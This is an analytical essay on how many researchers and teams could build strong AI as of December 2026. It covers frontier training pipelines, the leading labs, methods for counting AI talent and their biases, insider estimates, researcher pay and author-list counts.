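# How many teams could build strong AI, and are they working on the same problems?

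## What has to be counted, and why it matters

Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Several companies have made it their stated goal, and none has clearly reached it. People who ask how crowded the field is tend to ask three questions at once: how many people have the skills to take part, how many teams could use those skills on a full project, and whether the teams are working on the same problems. One count can be high while another is low. A thousand able researchers might form one team at a single company or ten teams at ten companies, and if all ten teams have the same plan, they are still, in one important sense, making a single attempt.

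A team here means a group under one direction that could complete a strong-AI project, whether it is a company, a division or an academic group. Its research agenda is the problems it chooses to work on and the methods it tries. Company names are only a rough guide to teams. Google owns a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, much of it is unavailable to Google's own AI lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies.

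Philosophers use "strong AI" differently. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the name to the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and can literally understand things. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is only a powerful tool for studying the mind. His Chinese room argument attacks the first claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, its broader conclusion is that computers can at best simulate the biological processes that produce minds. A machine that did all of a chemist's intellectual work would not settle that dispute, so the dispute does not affect how many teams could build one.

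Strong AI does not exist, so nobody can list the skills needed to build it. That makes it hard to count the people who could. The closest skill outsiders can observe is the ability to build a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. A capable researcher here means someone with the skills to help build one. This substitution could mislead. The engineers now at the leading labs are the right people to count if strong AI comes from pushing current methods further, but if it needs a new idea, the person who has it may work somewhere without a large computing cluster.

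### How a frontier model is made

Leading developers disclose little about their methods. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives one of the fuller views of how models are built. It describes six models and was published with their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its makers compare it mainly with other models that anyone can download, and it trails on expert-level science. But it was built in broadly the same stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes for general-purpose AI.

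Developers start by gathering text, code and other data. They remove duplicates and harmful content, then convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. The K2 Team also generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Pre-training comes next, and is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict very large amounts of data, which for a language model usually means predicting the next token in a text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes pre-training as often the stage that takes the most computation and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

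Finding out that a setting was wrong is expensive in a run on that scale, so the K2 Team made its main decisions on small models first. It fitted a rule for how the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the model, should vary with the model's size. It chose the mix of web text, code and mathematics by predicting the test scores each mix would produce in full-size training. It then trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens. Much of the skill in pre-training is knowing which results from small models will hold at full size. A shorter stage afterwards, on 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, increased the length of text the model could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

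The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for good results. The reward can come from a person's judgement or from an automatic check. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, lists checks such as unit tests for code, proof checkers for mathematics, and completed tasks for agents, which are systems that carry out work with tools. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to decline to answer. Each version acted in a setting such as a sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had worked. The team then merged the five into one model in a few minutes. According to the review, rewards of this kind let a lab add capability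 in a field it chooses, so two labs with identical skills can begin to develop different capabilities at this stage.

This stage also takes a good deal of craft. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team avoided this by alternating mathematics with coding. Small models also tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training on extended tasks, and two of them needed an extra stage to fix this. The K2 Team wrote these fixes down, but most such fixes stay inside the lab that found them as tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and which is hard to get from papers.

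Teams test their models throughout this process to catch abilities that get worse as others improve, and to decide what to train next. For instance, tests on the merged K2 model showed that it had trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software around agents, so a last round of training used worked demonstrations to address that weakness.

Training strong AI also takes engineering that is easy to overlook from outside. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe training at Meta on clusters of about 100,000 graphics processors. At that size they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Normally all the processors must then stop and restart together, which takes up to 10 minutes and leaves only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. Their method divides the cluster into groups that can fail and recover separately while the rest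 keep training, which raises that share to 80%. Some faults give no sign when they occur. In an earlier run on 32,000 processors, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced the errors to seven machines, in investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, the problem was in 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion.

Someone who is very good at choosing data may have no idea how to find that machine. The contributor list in *K2-Horizon* reflects this division of labour, with separate headings for data at each stage, machine learning and infrastructure, evaluation, running the finished model, and project management. One of the two project leaders, Zhengzhong Liu, appears under six headings, so adding up the names under each heading would count the same person six times. Anyone estimating the number of capable researchers needs to state which skills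 are required, and whether one person must have all of them or a group can have them between its members.

The number of people and the number of teams also diverge over time. The Meta paper lists 23 authors, including one affiliated with Thinking Machines and another with Genesis Molecular AI, both young companies. If they moved there after doing this work, which seems likely, more companies now have someone who knows how to run such a cluster, but the number of people who know how has stayed the same.

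### The leading developers in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are in front. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, it set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. By 26 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI*, had the two companies tied at 174 and called the frontier a two-horse race. Almost anyone would include Google among the leaders. *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), adds xAI, now merged with SpaceX, to make four American leaders. Meta released its Muse Wonder models in October, and Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that they match or beat the leaders' latest models on benchmarks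 that Meta itself published. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi make the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code.

Every entry on that list is a company. Where to end the list is a matter of judgment, since "near the frontier" has no agreed definition, and Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of such firms, has no formal criteria for inclusion. Surveys of AGI projects, which are broader, have the same problem. One fairly firm criterion is that a frontier lab trains frontier models itself. A developer can get surprisingly far by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable results from as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to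 copy from, so it cannot directly advance the frontier.

### Why the answers matter

In August 2026, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* compared the leading labs to racing drivers under a yellow flag, because they seemed to have slowed down together without any formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed it.

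Arrangements like these get harder to hold together as the number of teams grows. Suppose each team has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreed pace for a year, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep to it is 0.95³, or about 86%, for three teams and 0.95¹², or about 54%, for twelve. In practice, teams under the same pressures will tend to keep or break the agreement together, which narrows the gap between the two figures. Still, a single team outside the agreement may be enough to make the others give it up. More firms also means more sets of written rules. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary, and a common rule would have to fit all of those frameworks.

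Whether the teams have similar plans matters about as much as how many there are. A cap on the size of training runs constrains a lab that advances by ever larger runs, but a lab with a cheaper method could sign the same agreement and lose nothing. So a rule is easier to write, and fairer, when it affects every lab's work in the same way. Similar plans don't necessarily make labs want such a rule, though. Labs pursuing the same result may feel more pressure to get there first, and what rivals know of each other's progress can change how much risk they accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can lead developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

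Duplicated work leaves other approaches untried. Suppose any one approach to a hard problem has a 30% chance of working at all. If five teams all try the same approach, their combined chance of success is at most 30%, however well they do it. If they try five unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. These figures are invented, and real approaches are never wholly unrelated. Someone who wants strong AI to arrive slowly might be glad of the overlap, but the neglected approaches could include some that are easier to understand and control, and that person would presumably want those tried.

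### From people to overlap

The first thing to count is people with the necessary skills, because their number limits how many teams can exist. If 2,000 people had the skills and a full project needed 100 of them (again, invented figures), there could be at most 20 teams. If the number of existing teams were close to 20, that would suggest that skill is what limits them. If it were eight, that would suggest another barrier, perhaps money, compute or data, or perhaps that good researchers prefer to join a lab that already has all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so money is a plausible barrier. It matters which barrier it is, because one large investment can remove a shortage of funds but not a shortage of experience.

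Once the barriers are known, the next question is what the remaining teams will do. If they all use one class of algorithms, meaning methods that share a basic design but differ in settings, size and details, a competitor's next step may be fairly predictable. Overlap between agendas comes last because measuring it requires a list of teams and some understanding of their methods. It is also the hardest of these to see from outside, because labs keep their plans private and use some of their systems only internally. Observers have to infer the labs' agendas from what they publish, whom they hire and what they sell.

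## Counting AI researchers from profiles and papers

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI researchers, so estimates of their number usually rely on degrees, online profiles (mostly on LinkedIn, a professional networking site), published papers, or papers at a particular conference. Each source covers a somewhat different group of people. A degree shows what someone studied, perhaps long ago, while a profile contains what they want employers to know. A paper shows that its author did research and was free to publish it, which many company employees are not.

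The next step is to choose a filter, the rule for who counts as an AI researcher. It might require a PhD, certain words in a profile, or a paper at one of a fixed set of conferences. Most of the disagreement between published counts comes from differences in this rule.

Whoever is counting then removes duplicates. One person may appear under two spellings or two employers, and different people may share a name. Removing duplicates matters most when a count combines several sources, since someone with both a LinkedIn profile and a conference paper should count once.

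The last step is to correct for people missed by both searches, and the overlap between the two lists can help. Suppose a search of papers finds 400 people, a search of profiles finds 500, and 200 people are on both lists (invented figures). The profile search found half of the people on the paper list. If it also found half of everyone else, there are about 1,000 people in all, though the two lists name only 700. Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Staff at a secretive lab may be missing from both, in which case even the corrected total is too low.

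### The counts of 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI services, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the expertise to create machine-learning systems. Recruiters and journalists repeated the figure widely, though it wasn't clear how the company had reached it. That December the Chinese internet company Tencent put the number of AI researchers and practitioners at 200,000 to 300,000. In February 2018 Element AI published three new figures and explained some of its method. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) reports both. Later that year Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company whose software gathers facts from the web, published a much larger count, described in Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*.

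| Count | People | Who passed the filter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2018 | about 5,000 | People publishing and presenting at academic AI conferences | IndustryWeek |
| Element AI, 2017 | fewer than 10,000 | People active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years | IndustryWeek |
| Element AI, 2018 | about 22,000 | LinkedIn members with a recent PhD, a technical term such as "deep learning" in the profile, and coding skills | IndustryWeek |
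| Element AI, 2018 | at most 90,000 | The same, with a PhD of any date | IndustryWeek |
| Tencent, 2017 | 200,000–300,000 | AI researchers and industry practitioners | IndustryWeek |
| Diffbot, 2018 | 720,325 | Anyone with machine-learning skills, with or without a PhD, found in CVs, staff pages, papers, news and code sites in several languages | Xconomy |

The highest figure is more than 140 times the lowest because the counts use different filters. Counting people with a recent PhD and the right words in their profiles, instead of people who present at conferences, multiplies the count by 4.4. Accepting a PhD of any date multiplies it by another 4.1. Dropping the PhD requirement and searching the open web instead of LinkedIn multiplies it by another 8. These figures could all be roughly right about the people they cover, but Diffbot's figure covers the wrong group for estimating how many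 researchers could lead a project.

Sources disagree about one of the filters. IndustryWeek says the 22,000 had earned their PhDs since 2015. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* says they had earned them no later than 2015, so that everyone had some years of work experience. IndustryWeek's version fits the numbers better. If 22,000 people had finished by 2015 and the total was close to 90,000, nearly 68,000 would have had to finish in the next two years or so, which is hard to believe.

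In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, a 2019 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold compared the three companies' counts. They concluded that no single number is correct, because the skills that matter depend on the kind of AI work. It seemed to them that Tencent and Diffbot had included people with only basic machine-learning skills, or even just software skills, while Element AI had tried to count people who could contribute to cutting-edge progress. They also noted that Element AI's and Diffbot's methods were weak on China, because few people there use LinkedIn, Element AI's main source, and Diffbot's software covered little of the Chinese web. As of 2019, they knew of no credible estimate of China's AI workforce.

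Two of the companies also had a commercial interest in their counts. As IndustryWeek pointed out, Element AI's services look more attractive to customers who believe they could never hire AI researchers themselves. Its chief executive replied that he wanted governments and universities to train more of them. Diffbot published its count partly to show off its search engine, and a large number helped it do that. These interests may have influenced which definition each company chose, though they don't make either count wrong.

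Changing the filter between editions can also look like growth. Element AI's next report (2019) counted 22,400 authors at 21 conferences, up from three conferences the year before. That is more than four times the earlier count of 5,000. VentureBeat (2019) gives the increase since 2017 as 19%, which would mean that the wider set of conferences already had about 18,800 authors in 2017. If the 5,000 came from the original three conferences, roughly four-fifths of the apparent growth came from adding conferences. The LinkedIn count rose by 66% in the same year, to more than 36,000. Some of those people were surely new to the field, but others may only have added "deep learning" to their profiles.

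### Authors at one conference

Using a single conference avoids that problem. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, uses authors at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. NeurIPS is a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives.

MacroPolo randomly sampled 186 of the 2,671 papers at the 2022 conference, because looking up thousands of careers by hand was impractical. The sampled papers had 867 authors. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* lists the details that staff collected from LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, including each author's first degree, graduate school, current employer, country, and whether the author was still a graduate student. MacroPolo used the country of the first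 degree as a rough proxy for the country of origin. If an author had two employers, it counted the one in the email address on the paper. To rank institutions, MacroPolo gave each paper one point and split it equally among the authors, so a paper by one author at Tsinghua and one at Stanford gave each university half a point.

MacroPolo put its margin of error at 7 percentage points. A random sample of 867 independent people would have a margin of about 3.3 points, but MacroPolo's 867 people came from only 186 papers, and 7 points is about right for a sample of 186. Co-authors often work in the same building, so if one author works in Beijing, the others on that paper are much more likely to work there too. The sample therefore holds less information than 867 independent people would provide.

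Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the project and published the 2025 results in September 2026. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that NeurIPS had accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and that AI tools helped the team cover more than 10,000 of those authors, or 40%. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), gives the exact number as 10,280. The career histories came from OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. People checked the AI tools' output, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

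The main result was that China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025. The share of these researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, and the share in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to the more exact figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Both changes are well outside the 7-point margin on the 2022 figures.

The two samples were also chosen differently, though. The 2022 sample was random, while the 2025 sample, as Stan describes it, consists of authors with full career histories, and people who fill in their profiles completely may not be typical. China's true share could have stayed at 27% only if about 18% of the 15,397 authors outside the sample worked there, compared with 41% of those inside it. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so it's fairly safe to say that China's share rose, but the size of the rise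 is less certain. *The Economist* analysed the same conference separately and found that 51% of the authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网, six points below the 57% that Carnegie found had a Chinese first degree.

The larger problem is that many of these authors may not be able to build strong AI. Many are students, which is why MacroPolo recorded student status. The three highest-ranked institutions in 2025 were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. Google ranked first in 2022, and may have fallen partly because industry researchers are publishing less. Yet companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own, and universities made one on their own, according to Stanford HAI. NeurIPS papers also cover many topics besides large models, so an author might have proved a theorem about a small network and never run a training job on more than a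 few processors.

The size of the group also depends on how many papers NeurIPS accepts, which rose from 1,428 in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025. If the elite are defined as NeurIPS authors, their number grows whenever the conference does. MacroPolo partly addressed this with a much stricter filter, oral presentations, which it treated as approximately the top 2% of researchers. The 190 oral papers in 2022 had 955 authors, few enough for the staff to look up every one, so there was no sampling error. Researchers can also avoid the problem by following the same people over time, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) did by updating the records of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample.

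### Five totals for one country

The counts still differ widely. Five figures for the United States, all from 2025 or 2026, range from under 9,000 people to 28 million.

Applying Carnegie's 34.2% to all 25,677 NeurIPS authors gives about 8,800 working in the United States. The analytics firm Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) gave 30,000 for China. A 70% rise in about 16 months is so fast that the counting method may also have changed.

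Stanford HAI gives a far higher number, 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025. India comes next with 50,460, then Germany with 48,520, the United Kingdom with 34,370 and Canada with 31,450. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their visible output, including research, data collections and new models. Only 42% of those in the United States have PhDs, so counting only people with PhDs would cut the US total to about 93,000, which is still more than Element AI's 2018 upper estimate for the whole world. Healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialisations, so many of these people do work that has little to do with frontier models.

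Zeki's data also leave out China. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) uses these data to claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but they can only support that claim for the countries Zeki covers. Digital Science counts more than three times as many researchers in China as in the United States.

The larger totals are based on jobs. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimate for CSET that 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. They had experts label about 1,000 job advertisements by hand, then trained a program to pick out roles that involve building AI rather than just using it. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements the program picked out by the number of people employed. The program picked out about 52% of advertisements for data scientists, for example,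 so 100,000 employed data scientists would add 52,000 to the total. This method assumes that the people already in a job resemble the people employers now want for it, which nobody has tested for AI roles. CSET's previous definition, which used occupation alone, would give nearly 28 million AI workers from the same data.

CSET's new definition cut its estimate by a factor of 54. The newer figure is much more useful, but the definition is based on the skills of the ordinary AI industry, so it still covers project managers and people who build in-house tools for banks or retailers. The figure is at best a very loose upper limit on the number of people in the United States who could help build a frontier model.

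### A count that states its uncertainty

Most of these totals are single numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the true figure might be a tenth higher or ten times higher. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) do better in *How much technical talent is there?* by giving a range for how many people inside IT consultancies could do technical AI safety research. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services and together employed about 3.27 million people. Their median estimate is 1,121 highly technical people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. Under their model, there is a 10% chance that the number is below that range and a 10% chance that it is above it.

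They began by listing the skills a person must have to be counted: training a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, turning a written method into working code, finding out why training has gone wrong, and following research papers. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so a competent research engineer could meet this standard, which is far below what a frontier lab needs. But unlike the term "AI talent", this definition is specific enough for another researcher to apply.

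Two people then independently judged 585 LinkedIn CVs against the definition and accepted 153. The researchers used these judgments to measure the errors of six automatic methods, three keyword searches and three language models. The best combination identified 79% of the experts and rejected 93% of everyone else.

A false-positive rate of 7.4% is far too high for a straightforward count. Among 3.27 million people, it would wrongly label about 242,000 as experts, while the search would find fewer than 900 real ones if the true number is near 1,100. The same problem affects any search for a rare kind of person in a large population, including a LinkedIn search that reports no error rate.

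Schons and colleagues started from an assumed share of experts for each size of company, averaging 10% in firms with fewer than 100 employees and 0.1% in firms with more than 10,000. They then updated that share using the automatic judges' verdicts on each CV. In a simplified version of this calculation, a positive verdict from the combined judges multiplies the odds that someone is an expert by about 10.7. This raises the probability from 10% to 54% in a small firm, but only from 0.1% to about 1% for the same CV in a giant firm.

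The researchers ran the whole calculation 1,000 times, each time redrawing the hand-judged CVs, the starting shares and the other uncertain inputs, and took the interval from the spread of the results. Much of the interval's width comes from the 20 largest companies, where the estimate runs from 57 to 1,474 people. For most companies of that size, the researchers had only keyword totals from LinkedIn and no individual CVs.

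They also tested eight consultancies directly with a three-day research task. Three scored above 90%, two did well enough for a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Results from eight volunteers can't confirm a figure of 1,121, but they show that some consultancies have people with these skills, which a CV search alone cannot show.

### The people who go missing

In the same study, Schons and colleagues checked their method on well-known AI companies, and it performed badly. They estimated that Anthropic had nine research staff out of 2,000 employees, with an interval from 1 to 26, that OpenAI had 96 out of 6,500, and that Thinking Machines had none out of 67. They call the Anthropic figure implausibly low.

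The researchers trace the error mainly to the starting shares, which they had set for consultancies. For a company the size of OpenAI, the method assumed that about 1% of staff were experts. The three language models each counted between 397 and 845 of its employees as experts, but the assumption pulled the final estimate down to 96. For Anthropic, the researchers had only keyword totals, not individually assessed CVs. The interval of 1 to 26 covered only the kinds of uncertainty they had built into the model, which did not include a wrong starting share for a frontier lab. A stated interval is useful, but it holds only for the sort of organisation the method was built on.

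Better starting shares would fix part of this, but they would not help with employees whose profiles are nearly empty. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have the job title "member of technical staff", which gives a keyword search almost nothing to find, and they have little need to advertise their skills when recruiters already know where they work. In 2018, Diffbot's chief executive told Xconomy that new graduates and jobseekers commonly create LinkedIn profiles, but that leading experts are easier to find through other sources, including papers, staff pages and code sites. A lab that keeps its methods secret leaves few of those either.

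Counts based on profiles and papers therefore include tens of thousands of students, applied specialists and people with one good paper, while missing many of the few thousand employees at the labs that train frontier models. These errors do not cancel out, because the people wrongly included and the people missed have different skills. Insiders, who can see the missing group, have estimated that fewer than 1,000 people could build a leading model, which is less than a twentieth of the number of authors at a single NeurIPS conference.

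## Estimating how many people could build a leading model

The insiders' estimates come from interviews. The journalist Alex Heath interviewed Naveen Rao, who ran AI at the software company Databricks, for The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), and David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab, for *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (2025). Luan had earlier led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Eight people gave Reuters their estimates in 2025. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a far higher estimate on television, as Ma (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*. The most recent estimate, from a headhunter named York, covers only China and appeared in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 36氪.

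| Who | When | Estimate | Skill they meant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveen Rao | December 2024 | under 1,000 | Building a new frontier model | The Verge |
| Eight unnamed people | 2025 | a few dozen to around 1,000 | Making an outsized individual contribution to large language models | Reuters |
| David Luan | August 2025 | under 150 | Planning and training a frontier model as a whole, with a huge compute budget | Heath |
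| David Luan | August 2025 | about 500 more | Contributing a great deal to a project led by some of the 150 | Heath |
| Sam Altman | August 2025 | many thousands within reach, perhaps hundreds of thousands in the world | Discovering the ideas still needed for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability | Ma |
| York | 2026 | 200 in China | Leading large-scale pre-training | 36氪 |

Altman's highest figure is more than 600 times Luan's lowest. The estimates near 1,000 are less independent than they look. Heath suggested the number to Rao by asking whether he would put it under 1,000, and Rao answered "Yeah." Heath also seems to have introduced the figure of 1,000 in the conversation with Luan, whose own figures add up to about 650. People who recruit for the same few labs also talk to each other, so a round number can spread without anyone having counted.

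Nearly all of these people had something to gain from their answer. Rao and Luan were both hiring. Amazon had hired Luan and his co-founders from the start-up Adept and licensed its technology, and Luan told Heath that the prices companies pay for such people are rational because there are so few of them. A headhunter's services are worth more when candidates are hard to find. Altman, by contrast, had reason to give a high number, because losing a dozen staff matters less if many thousands of people can do the work. Meta was trying to hire his staff with signing bonuses that he put at $100 million, and he complained that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names".

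The estimates may still be right, and insiders have better information than outsiders, but insiders can also misjudge their own field badly. In the same interview, Rao said that AI models had essentially stopped improving, yet they have become much better in the two years since.

Rao also counted only researchers. He described the people who scale up a model as infrastructure talent, which he expected to become more plentiful. But a lab where a processor fails every 18 minutes needs those people too, so a count of everyone required for a frontier project would be higher than his.

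### People who have done it, could do it or could learn it

Luan's 150 are the people he would trust with an enormous compute budget. People usually earn that trust by directing a large training run, but few get the chance. 36氪 reports that only a few big companies and top laboratories can offer experience of training on 10,000 chips, and that very few of their staff ever direct a run. The number of people who have directed a large run would therefore be small even if the ability were common.

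Altman gave a much larger figure than Luan, but for a different skill. He told CNBC that the labs were betting on a handful of algorithmic ideas and a "medium-sized handful of people" to find them. He then said that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could probably do this kind of work. These claims are compatible, because if 100,000 people are able to find five missing ideas, a few will find them first even though the rest were just as able. Altman's figure doesn't contradict Luan's either, since someone who could think of a better algorithm might not know how to run it on 100,000 processors.

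Two kinds of people fall between these groups, those who could do the work now but have never had the chance and those who could learn it in a few years. Luan thought newcomers could learn the work quickly if they worked beside a few people who had learned from earlier training runs. Some of the best researchers he knew had started only three or four years earlier, and he had seen people from physics and quantitative finance become useful very fast. Reuters similarly reports that Anthropic had hired theoretical physicists.

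That condition only loosely limits how fast the pool can grow. If each of Luan's 650 people brought one newcomer up to their level every three and a half years (an invented rate), the group would reach 1,300 by early 2029. The estimates from Luan, Rao and the people who spoke to Reuters are probably too low for December 2026. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and drew many people into the field, and on Luan's timescale the most able of them would have reached the frontier in 2026, after those estimates were made.

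The number of leading positions may grow more slowly than the number of people who could fill them. In ordinary software, Luan explained to Heath, one person can build the save feature while another builds cloud storage. But training a model produces a single set of parameters, so a decision in pre-training can disrupt the work of whoever runs reinforcement learning. He would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred average ones. If other labs share this preference, some people who could lead a project will never be asked to, and an estimate that counts only people in top jobs will miss them.

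Counting the people employed at the labs also leaves out those who have left but still know how to train a large model. Luan has since left Amazon, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*, and Rao left Databricks to found a company that makes a new type of computer, according to Bloomberg's *Databricks AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* (2025).

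### What very high pay implies about scarcity

People who argue that top AI researchers are extremely scarce most often cite their pay, which seems to imply that they are vastly better than everyone else. According to Reuters, top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year in 2025, and Google DeepMind offered some people $20 million. By comparison, top engineers at big technology companies averaged about $542,000 in salary and shares.

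Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The economist Sherwin Rosen used the term "superstar effect" for markets in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. Fame can work similarly. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. The superstar effect requires that one person's work reach a very large market, and that several less able people be a poor substitute for one better person.

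AI research seems to meet both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all of its users at once, and a lab can't easily make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them, because it has only enough compute for a limited number of experiments. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher gets insights from three of them and a "merely very good" one from two, and hiring a second very good researcher doesn't add a third insight because the lab still can't run more experiments.

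That last step holds if the better researcher is better at choosing which experiments to run. Two very good researchers who share ten slots can run five each, and they still end up with about two insights between them. But the step may fail if the skill lies in interpreting results, because both researchers can study all ten experiments. If each independently has a 20% chance of learning something from any given experiment, together they would learn from 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of them. That is 3.6 out of ten, which is more than the superstar gets. Epoch AI mostly has skill at choosing experiments in mind, since it stresses intuition about which ones are worth running.

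On that reading, the very good researcher would need 15 experiments to get the three insights that the best researcher gets from ten, so the best researcher saves the lab five large experiments. 36氪 puts the computing cost of one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million. At 50 million each, five experiments cost 250 million yuan. A lab could pay the best researcher 100 million yuan a year, which the very top people in China reportedly earn, and still save money, even though that researcher is only one and a half times as productive as the very good one.

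High pay still suggests that labs see few people at the very top. If dozens of people were recognisably as good as the best researcher, a lab could hire any of them and the premium would shrink. Epoch AI accepts this point in a footnote. Real differences in ability may also be large. Epoch AI notes that if research requires many skills that multiply together, a few people will be far ahead of the rest. Someone who was 50% better than a colleague at each of five such skills would be 7.6 times as productive. Nobody has a good way to measure researcher quality, so it's hard to know how much of the pay gap comes from differences in ability.

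Part of top researchers' pay may reflect secret information rather than ability. They know the results of expensive experiments that a rival hasn't run, and hiring one of them can be cheaper for the rival than repeating the work. Researchers hired for this reason become less scarce as people change jobs and the results spread.

Reports from China also suggest that pay depends heavily on how many positions are open. ByteDance's AI division offered some interns 8,000 yuan a day in 2025, according to 凤凰网. A year later, someone in the industry had heard of a well-known start-up paying 250 yuan to people with similar degrees and papers. That figure is hearsay, and 36氪 found large companies still paying 5,000 to 6,000 yuan to doctoral interns in their core fields. But if pay for similar people can vary or fall that much, it's a poor guide to how many of them there are.

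In counting possible teams, very good researchers matter at least as much as the top ones. A lab of very good researchers would still learn from two experiments in ten. It would progress more slowly than the leaders, or spend more on compute to keep up, but it could build a strong model. The enormous pay of top researchers is almost no evidence of how many very good ones there are.

### A count from author lists

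Counting names on model reports relies less on personal impressions. This method involves choosing the reports, deciding which contributors are core, counting them, and multiplying by the number of labs near the frontier. The result depends most on who is considered core. For example, in a June 2026 study published by the Hoover Institution with Stanford HAI, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers, only 31 of whom appear on all seven.

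The number of labs is also uncertain. The four American leaders are a reasonable minimum, and adding Meta and the six Chinese developers makes 11. If every lab resembled DeepSeek and nobody appeared on two labs' lists, the totals would be:

| People counted at each lab | 4 labs | 11 labs |
|---|---|---|
| 31, the authors of every main paper | 124 | 341 |
| 356, the authors of any main paper | 1,424 | 3,916 |

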